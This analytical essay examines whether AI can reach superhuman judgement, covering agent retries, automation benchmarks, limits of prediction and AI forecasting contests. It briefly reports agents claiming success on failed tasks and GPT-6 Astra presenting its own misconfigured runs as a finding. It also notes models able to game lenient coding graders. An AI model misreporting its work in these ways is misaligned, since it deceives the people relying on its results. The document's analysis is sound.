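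The agent does much better if it can check its work quickly and easily. Suppose a reliable test shows at once whether the weak step has worked, and the agent can try that step up to five times. The chance of five failures in a row is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%, so the step now succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job succeeds 82% of the time. The step takes fewer than two attempts on average. If the agent can also check each of the other steps and retry it once, the job succeeds about 99% of the time. In this case, a computer's speed makes up for mediocre reasoning, as the combination argument requires.

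The test has to be reliable, though, and an agent's judgment of its own work often isn't. The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from Zapier, a company that sells workflow automation, covers office tasks that run across several apps. In one analysis of models older than today's best, agents reported success in 72% of failures with Claude Opus, 84% with GPT-5.4 and 91% with Gemini. An agent that mistakes failure for success that often will usually stop at its first wrong result. If its own report is the only check, retrying raises the weak step's success rate from 60% to between 62% and 68%, no matter how many attempts it has.

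| What changes | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The nineteen good steps become perfect | 60% |
| The agent retries the weak step, with its own report as the check | 51–56% |
| The agent retries the weak step up to five times, with a reliable check | 82% |
| It can also check every other step and retry it once | 99% |

Real attempts are also less independent than this arithmetic assumes. On a test of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 88.0% of the time in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The comparison model rose only from 55.9% to 68.7%, whereas four independent attempts would have brought it to about 96%. Evidently it failed many problems every time. Retrying helps when a model fails by chance, but it does little when the model doesn't know how to solve the problem.

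The same goes for running many copies in parallel. Exact copies share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies of one model are a much less varied team than a thousand people. Varying the instructions or mixing different models should help somewhat.

Where retrying works, it is getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, and an agent that can afford five attempts now could make twenty next year on the same budget.

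Smith's examples vary in how well they meet this test. The four-colour proof split into many cases that a computer could check one by one, and mathematics in general is the best case for his argument because a program can check a formal proof. Finding out what other fields call a concept works nearly as well, since a specialist can confirm each name quickly. Extracting the main conclusions of an entire literature splits easily into papers, but checking the summary requires reading a good part of the literature. Choosing a research question doesn't split, and it can take years to learn whether the choice was good.

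In March, one of Smith's readers wrote that putting hundreds of agents on obscure problems makes mistakes much more likely, and that it is unclear how to verify some kinds of work. If AI produces results faster than anyone can check them, checking becomes the bottleneck.

### Chimpanzees and rabbits

Smith defends jaggedness by comparing people with animals, but the evidence that chimpanzees beat people at working memory and game theory is weaker than he implies.

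The claim about memory comes from Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). Numerals appeared at scattered places on a touch screen, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals beneath them. When five numerals were visible for 210 milliseconds, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of the trials right, while university students got about 40%. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people given comparable practice could match his accuracy, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) also concluded that practice explained the difference.

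The game-theory result has held up better, but it shows an advantage only in simple, repeated contests, not in game theory as a whole. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Christopher Martin and colleagues had six chimpanzees play a kind of hide-and-seek in pairs. Each player chose left or right on a screen. One won if the choices matched and the other if they differed, so both had reason to be unpredictable. Game theory gives the proportions of left and right at which neither player can gain by changing. Over three such games, the chimpanzees came closer to these proportions than two groups of people did, one in Japan and one in Guinea.

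Smith's point still holds, because he needs only one mental ability in which some animal beats people, and his example of a rabbit's hearing is enough. The bigger problem is that AI's weaknesses matter more than people's do. The tasks on which chimpanzees beat people, if there are any, hardly matter to anything else people do. AI's remaining weaknesses include learning from experience and judging its own work, and a great many jobs depend on both. If people could not learn from experience, it would seem odd to call them the most intelligent animal because of their arithmetic.

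The memory experiments also show people doing something that current models find hard. They were worse than Ayumu, they practised, and they caught up.

### Whole jobs in late 2026

If one weak step can spoil a job, AI should do much better on short tasks than on whole pieces of work. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers tasks ranging from graphic design to planning research projects. Epoch held each model's output to the same standards as its employees' work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

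The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow, Fable 5.1 put so much into its chart that it was hard to read.

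One failure illustrates the weak step well. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The wrong setting would have made that conclusion worthless even if every later step had been flawless.

A second round in November had a similar outcome. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings. They also tended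 to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. These last two habits matter most for Smith's argument, because a model that settles for its first attempt, or can't tell that another is better, gains little from being able to make hundreds.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work than Epoch's tasks, which come from a single organisation with high standards. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which means it fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. The best agent scored 2.5%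 when the benchmark came out. Better software around the models may account for some of the rise, and stronger models than Fable 5 have since come out.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while in most jobs somebody also has to work out what the task is, so even a much higher score would not show that AI could do a whole profession from end to end.

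How bad these results look for AI depends partly on how they are combined. An average gives AI credit for each requirement it meets, but an employer often needs all of them met. Similarly, a commenter on Hong and colleagues' summary mentioned a scoring method that penalises uneven performance and lowers GPT-5's score on the ten-domain AGI test from 57% to roughly 24%. Smith instead gives AI full credit for its strongest abilities.

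Like Smith, some experienced users give more weight to what a model does best. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mollick had given it very ambitious tasks, including starting a profitable business and doing original academic research, and Mowshowitz found the research interesting and useful. A person who tries many ambitious things and keeps the best results will see more of what a model can do than an employer who needs every task done properly. Mollick's label is also more modest than Smith's, since it means only that the model has human-level ability in some areas.

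### Why does the scientist still have a job?

The most natural objection to Smith came from a reader who asked why a physicist with a superintelligent AI would still be working. The reader thought only people can answer the question "what are we trying to do and why?", and that an AI that can't answer it is just a very impressive research assistant.

The best reply distinguishes two reasons for keeping a scientist involved. The first is to decide what the work is for. This doesn't count against the AI's intelligence, because even a vastly superior mind would have to find out what people wanted before it could help them get it. The physicist thought it would be easy to give AI systems goals, and didn't see their lack of drive as a major obstacle.

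The other reason is to catch mistakes. The physicist agreed with the essay, but his answer on this point weakens Smith's case. He wrote that the model could do in minutes some things that would take a doctoral student days, but that it also made "bone-headed assumptions" that derailed the work and that no person would ever make. It still needed close supervision. A system that makes such assumptions falls short of human-level reasoning in at least one respect, and the scientist is there to do the part it does poorly.

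A person and an AI together can still be far more productive than the person alone. Another reader, who claimed to be the world expert in their field, reported working more than ten times as fast as before, with no loss of quality. Most of that speed comes from the machine, but it is useful only because an expert can spot bad results quickly and reliably, which the model can't yet do for itself.

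The model can now do some tasks without this help. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now leave part of their basic chart-making to AI.

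## Why might some human abilities be close to the limit of what is possible?

The models that Epoch tested did worse on tasks that called for judgement than on clearly defined work. Smith's ceiling hypothesis is that AI may match the best people at some of these judgement tasks and then improve very little, because those people are already close to the limit of what is possible. Many people assume instead that such weaknesses are temporary, and that AI will surpass people at judgement as it did at arithmetic and chess.

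### Three claims in one

The first ability Smith has in mind is finding patterns in sparse data. For example, a person who has met someone only twice often has a fair idea whether to trust them.

Smith illustrates the hypothesis with *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Its two kinds of AI, the ship's computer and the android Data, roughly match people in taste, judgement, intuition and conversation, but are far better at mathematics and scientific modelling. Smith admits in a footnote that the human engineers often get the novel insights for the sake of the plot. The mathematician in his lunch example is Terence Tao, who he thinks would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" on that subject.

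Smith takes this possibility seriously on evolutionary grounds. The brain is small and has little room for raw memory and calculation, so it makes sense that people evolved to specialise in recognising patterns and passing them on, where a small brain can achieve the most. When people later built machines to do mental work, they started with the tasks they did worst themselves, because help was most useful there.

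This explains why people are better at judgement than at long division, but it doesn't show that their judgement is close to the best possible. Cheetahs evolved for speed, but a car can go faster. Smith blames people's poor memory on a lack of room, which presumably limits their judgement too.

The hypothesis also runs three claims together:

1. There is a limit to how well anything could do these tasks.
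2. The best people are already near it.
3. AI will therefore stay near the human level.

The first claim can be true without the second. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but no runner is close to that limit. The argument for the third claim depends on both of the others, and on AI working from the same information as people. The third claim might still come true for an unrelated reason, if developers never found a good way to train judgement.

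### How much error is unavoidable?

Forecasting is the easiest place to see what a limit would look like, because the limit has a formula. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability f. The Brier score is the square of the difference between f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is p, the expected score is:

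$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (p-f)^2$$

The last term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals p. The term p(1−p) is the irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible forecaster.

If p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21. A person who says 0.6 is wrong by ten percentage points but expects to score 0.22. Somebody who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects to score 0.25. The person who says 0.6 has therefore made three-quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing, and even a vastly superior mind could add only the last quarter.

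A small difference in score can still matter a lot when the two forecasters compete. If a ticket pays $1 when the event happens, the person who puts the chance at 60% will sell it for 65 cents. The perfect forecaster will buy it, making an average profit of 5 cents a ticket for as long as the other keeps selling.

The 0.7 also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a clue has two equally likely results, and the chance of the event is 95% given one and 45% given the other. Those average to 70%, so a forecaster who hasn't seen the clue can do no better than to say 70% every time. One who has seen it can say 95% or 45%, and the expected score falls to about 0.15.

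| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Knows nothing and says 50% | 0.25 |
| Says 60% | 0.22 |
| Says 70%, the best possible without the clue | 0.21 |
| Knows the clue and makes perfect use of it | 0.15 |

This is awkward for Smith because, in his combination argument, he says that AI has read far more than any person can. An AI that has read more has seen more of the clues, so its floor is lower. Even if people make nearly perfect use of what they know, an AI that knows more can beat them. In that case, the third claim is false even though the first two are true.

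It is more plausible that human ability is near the limit in subjects where extra knowledge hardly helps. Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins and then a special coin, whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads among the 100. A forecaster who has seen all 100 results can expect a Brier score of 0.2475 on the special coin (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who has seen none of them. There may be whole subjects like this, in which experts know far more than novices but predict only slightly better.

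### Chaos and exponential searches

By July, Smith had added chaos as a second reason to expect limits. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future, even if the system's laws are fixed. He points out that the resources needed to extract more information from data could then grow explosively, however much data there is.

If errors double every two days, measuring ten times more precisely adds about 6.6 days of useful prediction, because an error a tenth the size takes about 3.3 doublings to grow back. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds 20 days, and a million times adds 40. Each further week requires instruments another ten times more precise, and more intelligence can't change that.

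Smith slightly overstates the problem when he writes that a tiny error becomes a huge one "even a small distance into the future". How far ahead we can predict depends on how quickly errors grow. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but errors there take millions of years to matter, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

Foresight Institute's *Visualizing the cosmic all* gives an example from a series of science fiction novels, in which superhuman minds foresee, five years ahead, that a kitten will jump into a man's lap at the barber's and make the razor slip. No intelligence could do this, because quantum physics has uncertainty built in and measuring a particle disturbs it, so nobody can know the starting conditions precisely enough.

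Chaos is less of an obstacle to control than to prediction, though. A driver can't predict the gusts of wind on a long journey but can stay on the road by correcting the steering as they come. A system that observes and reacts quickly can get good results in a world it can't forecast, and computers react much faster than people.

Other limits come from computation. Raye notes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that in problems such as scheduling and planning, the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the problem's size. A driver with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and one more delivery multiplies that by 21. Raye also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that there is no general way to find out what an arbitrary program will do without running it. A superintelligence trying to predict another one might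 have to simulate it, which would take a lot of computation.

All of this supports the claim that limits exist, but it gives no reason to think people are near them. In route planning they clearly aren't, since ordinary software finds far better routes than anyone could by hand.

### Chollet's round ball

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the original ARC test, from which the ARC-AGI benchmarks descend. He made a more general version of the claim in a series of posts in March 2026, which Smith quotes. Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", whereas many people imagine it as a quantity like height, which can always increase. He compared making something more intelligent to making a ball rounder, since further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

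Towell explains in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. The theoretical best is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. No real machine can carry it out in full, but the method makes it reasonable to think that this efficiency has a limit.

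Chollet concedes that smart individuals aren't quite at the limit. He also grants that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he considers these separate from intelligence and thinks people can mostly get them from external tools. He and Smith therefore agree on the facts to a surprising extent, but Smith counts these advantages as superintelligence.

Towell accepts that intelligence isn't like height and that people learn efficiently from few examples, but rejects the comparison to a ball. One objection uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method is best across all possible problems. Chollet had relied on the same theorem in a 2017 essay against the possibility of an intelligence explosion, to which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem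 gives little support to either side, because it averages over every conceivable problem, and nearly all of those are patternless noise that nobody will ever need to solve.

Towell has a good point even without the theorem. The brain evolved to handle the problems of ancestral life, such as keeping track of a handful of companions or assembling a tool in a few steps. People can consciously hold only about seven items in mind at a time, which works well for problems that break into small pieces but badly for others.

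Towell's second objection is that external tools don't make up for this. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about how they relate a few at a time, and will miss any pattern that shows up only when all 500 are considered together. A protein's shape depends on interactions among a great many parts at once, and for decades biologists with notebooks, databases and supercomputers could not reliably predict it, before AlphaFold did. Smith similarly argues in July that a team of people can only use patterns that its members can notice individually and explain to each other, while an AI can work directly with patterns too diffuse to put into words.

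AlphaFold is strong evidence against Chollet's remark about tools but weaker evidence against Smith's hypothesis, which concerns everyday judgements from sparse data. AlphaFold learned the specialised task of predicting protein shapes from many structures that people had already measured.

Hunches are more directly relevant to Smith's list of abilities. An experienced mechanic may know that an engine is about to fail without being able to say how. Towell's speculative explanation is that the older, unconscious part of the brain has found a pattern too complex for conscious thought, which the mechanic experiences as a feeling. Even if that explanation is wrong, people are probably not near the limit of how well patterns can be communicated in language if they often know things they can't explain.

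Some of the evidence for Chollet's view is also out of date. Towell says that people score about 85% on the original ARC test and that AI scored much lower. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system handles new situations, so that test no longer shows people ahead. This doesn't prove that the model learns as efficiently as people do overall, because it trained on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime.

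### Is the world too random for superintelligence?

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student in the same field there, base their argument more on how the world works than on how the mind works. In April 2025 they published an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they meant that AI belonged with electricity, the car and the internet, not that it was unimportant.

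In the passage Smith quotes, they write that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks at which AI can "blow past human performance", as it did in chess. In many other tasks, they expect much of the error to be unavoidable and people to be close to that limit already. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This is a demanding comparison for AI because it includes teams of forecasters with simple automated tools.

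Tasks do differ in how much of the answer the available data contains. A photograph of an animal usually contains enough information to identify it, and programs kept getting better at doing so. But the data used to predict which people will commit a crime lacks most of what determines whether they will, so an elaborate model may add little to a simple formula.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that people can mistake the limit of their own abilities for the limit of what is possible. According to the reply, accuracy at predicting protein structures was stuck at about 40% until AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI has also proved theorems that people had worked on for years. The reply concludes that nobody with a lesser understanding of the world can tell how random it really is.

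That conclusion is hard to fault, but the two examples weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than they seem to. A theorem has a definite proof whether or not anybody has found it, so mathematics has no irreducible error, and a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore count both as exceptions, along with chess. But they said there would be relatively few exceptions, and these additions make the list rather long.

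Daniel Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but not with the conclusion they draw from it. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in July, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better at them than people. But he thinks forecasting is an exception and that AI will eventually be wildly superhuman at most other things. He likens judging superintelligence by its forecasts to judging it by Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He does consider persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor's other test case, a fair one. He also limits his claim about forecasting to the next couple of years and allows that it may not hold for a true superintelligence.

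The dispute is partly about how common each kind of task is. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual, while Reeves thinks election forecasting is. Neither side has a systematic count of mental tasks that would settle the question.

Even within forecasting, irreducible error varies a great deal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander observes that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep results unpredictable. He contrasts this with the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, which somebody who understood both AI and economics deeply enough might answer almost with certainty. He puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people.

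Alexander also thinks the debate about whether people have reached "the" limit is worn out. The limit must be at least slightly above the best human forecasters, because they have bad days, and below perfection, because some events are random even in principle. The useful question is how far the best forecasters are from the limit. He adds that a better forecaster would probably be better at noticing which questions to ask, such as whether a pandemic is coming when nobody has thought of it. The Brier score doesn't measure this skill, although it is a large part of what people mean by judgement.

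AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* offers a more sweeping reply, predicting that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that present estimates of what it can't do will no longer matter. If people are further from the limit than they think, such a loop could quickly disprove the second claim in Smith's hypothesis. It could not disprove the first, because no amount of self-improvement would let a system extract information that the data doesn't contain.

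The investor Clifford Sosin argues that the limit is the supply of facts. In a passage Smith quotes, he writes that we know only scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, those gaps are well behaved, so good reasoning is enough to reach the answer, and AI can be "close to godlike". Biology, materials and economies are complex systems, where almost anything may lie between two known facts. In *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, Sébastien summarises Sosin's essay as saying that in these fields somebody has to run the experiment, build the prototype or wait for the clinical trial.

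Sosin's limit is real, but it applies to both people and machines, and it doesn't show that human abilities are close to the best possible. Two scientists who have to wait for the same trial can still differ enormously in how well they choose what to test and how much they learn from the result. His argument better supports the claim that even a great superintelligence would take years to cure a disease than the claim that its judgement would resemble ours.

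### Would anyone notice a smarter chatbot?

Smith's only direct evidence for a ceiling is his impression that ordinary chatbots had hardly become more intelligent over the year to March 2026.

Others had a different impression, at least of later models. Sosin invited his readers to talk to Anthropic's Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and decide which was smarter. He clearly expected them to choose Fable. Smith cites Sosin in support of limits, so Sosin had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

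If Smith's impression was right, it has at least two other explanations. One is that people are bad at judging ability above their own. A chess beginner loses quickly to both a good club player and the world champion, and may not be able to tell which is better. Towell argues that nobody can follow reasoning that relates more things at once than a human mind can hold, so the listener has to take the answer on trust. Another explanation is that the questions in casual conversation are too easy. A better mind can't show that it is better when a thoughtful person can already give a fully satisfactory answer.

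The lunch example has this problem. Tao's advice is ordinary because being good at mathematics doesn't help him know what somebody else likes to eat. An old friend who knows the neighbourhood would give better advice, so Tao is not at the limit, and an AI with a record of every meal the person had enjoyed might do better still. The apparent limit on judgement may just be a lack of information about the person asking.

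A weakness of this explanation is that people can judge results even when they can't judge reasoning. They know whether they enjoyed a recommended film, so if AI recommendations became far better than a friend's, they would eventually notice, even if the conversation sounded no cleverer.

The other explanation is that AI companies can train some abilities much more easily than others. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise. Practice works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers someone can check easily and reliably. A program passes its tests or fails them, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from each. There is no comparable test of whether a model's advice to a grieving person was wise.

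Reed also stresses a difference in the data. The internet is full of code, which is the work itself, but for most other tasks it holds only descriptions, commentary and advice. He gives the board game Dominion as an example. A language model can write persuasively about strategy because it has read plenty of strategy guides, but nobody has trained it to win. This is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. In his words, there is "no Github for closing a Series B". GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company.

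Reed doubts that simulation can replace real-world feedback. He likes to spend weeks planning his strategy for a board game that takes about twelve hours, but his plans fail almost as soon as the other players start to move. An AI confined to a data centre would have the same trouble with customers or voters, who reveal their preferences only when they act. Reed also cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a coding test. A model that practised against such a grader could improve its score without improving its work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which gives his essay its title.

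Reed admits that part of his account is guesswork, but it fits Smith's observations better than the ceiling hypothesis does. Smith saw rapid progress in three areas, mathematics, coding and forecasting, and answers in all three can eventually be checked. Progress in forecasting is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because forecasting requires judgement from sparse data, an ability the hypothesis places near a ceiling. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that AI was only catching up with people and will slow down once it has.

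If Smith's ceiling exists, models that get plenty of honest feedback on their taste and judgement will stop improving at around the level of the best people. If Reed is right, they will keep improving, although AI companies may have to put their systems to work throughout the economy to collect the feedback. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but can't develop in isolation.

Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) calls it fundamentally anthropocentric to expect AI to level off near the human level. This is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose reason has nothing to do with human dignity, but it is a reasonable complaint about Smith's version. His evolutionary story would explain why people are good at judgement, but without an independent estimate of the limit, his only basis for placing it near the human level is that it is the level he knows.

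### How Smith's own view changed

Smith returned to the hypothesis in July. By then he was more confident about AI and better at defending the hypothesis. He said he had written the March passage "a year earlier", although only about four months had passed. He replaced his argument from evolution with the arguments from scarce information and from chaos, and he still thought superintelligent machines might never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

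The same essay casts doubt on the idea that people will remain the best at anything. Smith wrote that it was still possible to find mental tasks at which people were better, but that those advantages "tend to disappear almost as quickly as we can identify them".

By November he expected AI to become superhuman in most domains within a few years. He could technically still believe in the ceiling, because an AI could be better than everyone at judgement by only a small margin, like that of 0.21 over 0.22.

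## Are people near the limit in forecasting, judgement and taste?

If the ceiling hypothesis is right, AI will catch up with the best people at judgement and then more or less stop improving. Smith should therefore expect ties, but a tie alone is weak evidence of a limit, because an AI that goes on to overtake people would also draw level with them first. Better evidence would be that extra information stops helping, that combining different forecasters does no better than the best of them, and that the remaining errors come from bad luck rather than mistakes.

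### Forecasting

Researchers have tested forecasting more thoroughly than anything else on Smith's list. The ForecastBench contest compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. A program writes the contest's "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The "market" questions come from sites where people bet on events or estimate their chances. These questions often concern one-off events, so they test judgement better.

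Superforecasters clearly beat the best language model when they took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting contest in 2024. By spring 2026 their lead had shrunk to 0.017 on the Brier score, which the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated to about a year of AI progress. The institute expected AI to match them in November 2026, give or take a year.

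In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, a preliminary ranking put 17 entries ahead of the superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported the previous November that another team's system tied with the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

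"Indistinguishable" here means that the test could not detect a difference between them, which does not show that they are equal. The comparison also relies on predictions that the superforecasters made in 2024. The latest models answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for how hard each set was. It admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

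Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the matter, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The company also thinks some of the market questions, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are too easy to answer from databases.

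Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by putting people and AI systems ("bots") on the same questions at the same time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that chance could easily explain it. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the true outcome divided by the bots'. A gap of 0.26 means that the bots' probability was typically about a quarter of one per cent lower than the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which means that the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower.

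| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Good Judgment wrote that the professionals had led all of these contests "by a large margin", but that was no longer true by spring 2026. The best individual forecasters are still people. When Wilson ranked forecasters individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

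AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people took the first two places in the spring edition, which had about fifty questions, and an AI came third. In late August, with the summer edition still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, the firm whose system came third in the spring. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

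His explanation for the change poses a difficulty for the ceiling hypothesis. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, because it lacks the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience. But he now believes that forecasters often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. If he is right, AI could surpass the best human forecasters without surpassing them in judgement, and the abilities Smith lists would protect people less than they seem to.

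### Does a tie with the market show a limit?

A betting market's price is harder to beat than any one person's forecast, because it combines what many people know. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports how four chatbots forecast all 104 matches of the football tournament. About a day before each kick-off, each chatbot searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed an imaginary bet of up to $100.

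When there are three possible results, the Brier score adds up three squared errors, so scores are higher than for yes-or-no questions. Someone who gave each result a one-in-three chance every time would score 0.667.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | +8.0% |
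| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | +3.7% |

None of the four models beat the market. They chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, but their bets varied much more because some gave weight to the betting odds and others didn't. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the favourite 58% of the time, and it was the only model to lose money. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any model earned.

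This could mean that football results are nearly as predictable as they will ever be, since few goals are scored and a single deflection can decide a match. But we can't tell from this study, because the models' probabilities followed the market's almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly repeating the market price with small changes. A forecaster that copies the market will do about as well as the market, whether or not the market is near the limit.

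Copying is also a problem for ForecastBench, where some entrants see the market price before they answer. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown. By 11 August the contest had tested 527 forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of those with enough resolved market questions scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found none that had demonstrably beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

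An AI that ties with a prediction market is more interesting when it can't see the market's prices. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents on events after 1 July 2026, let them read only what had been published by that date, and blocked known prediction-market sites. On 54 questions that also had a price on the betting site Polymarket, the leading agents did about as well as the market, and the best three scored slightly above it. Without searching, every model did worse than the market. Some news articles may have quoted the odds, but the agents seem to have matched the market largely by reading what the traders had read.

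*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a similar test with 144 scored questions, found that all the models forecast less accurately than the market price, which was hidden from them. Each model worked from a fixed set of search results. Where a model was furthest behind the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading. Changing the search engine altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than changing the model did. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested older Claude models without any search. They improved on simply forecasting the average frequency of "yes" by only 0.024 to 0.033, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones.

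Better reasoning from the same facts has added rather little, as Smith, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But an AI can still do better by reading more public information.

There is also evidence that forecasts can improve on the market price. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the *AIA Forecaster* system was less accurate than the price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have included information that the price did not, or weighed some information better. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found hardly any such extra information in the leading models' forecasts over 25 ForecastBench rounds. In the one round with published human forecasts, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. A forecaster can add information without beating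 the market overall, by being right on some questions where the price is wrong and wrong on others. If people can still improve on the price, then models that match it also have room to improve.

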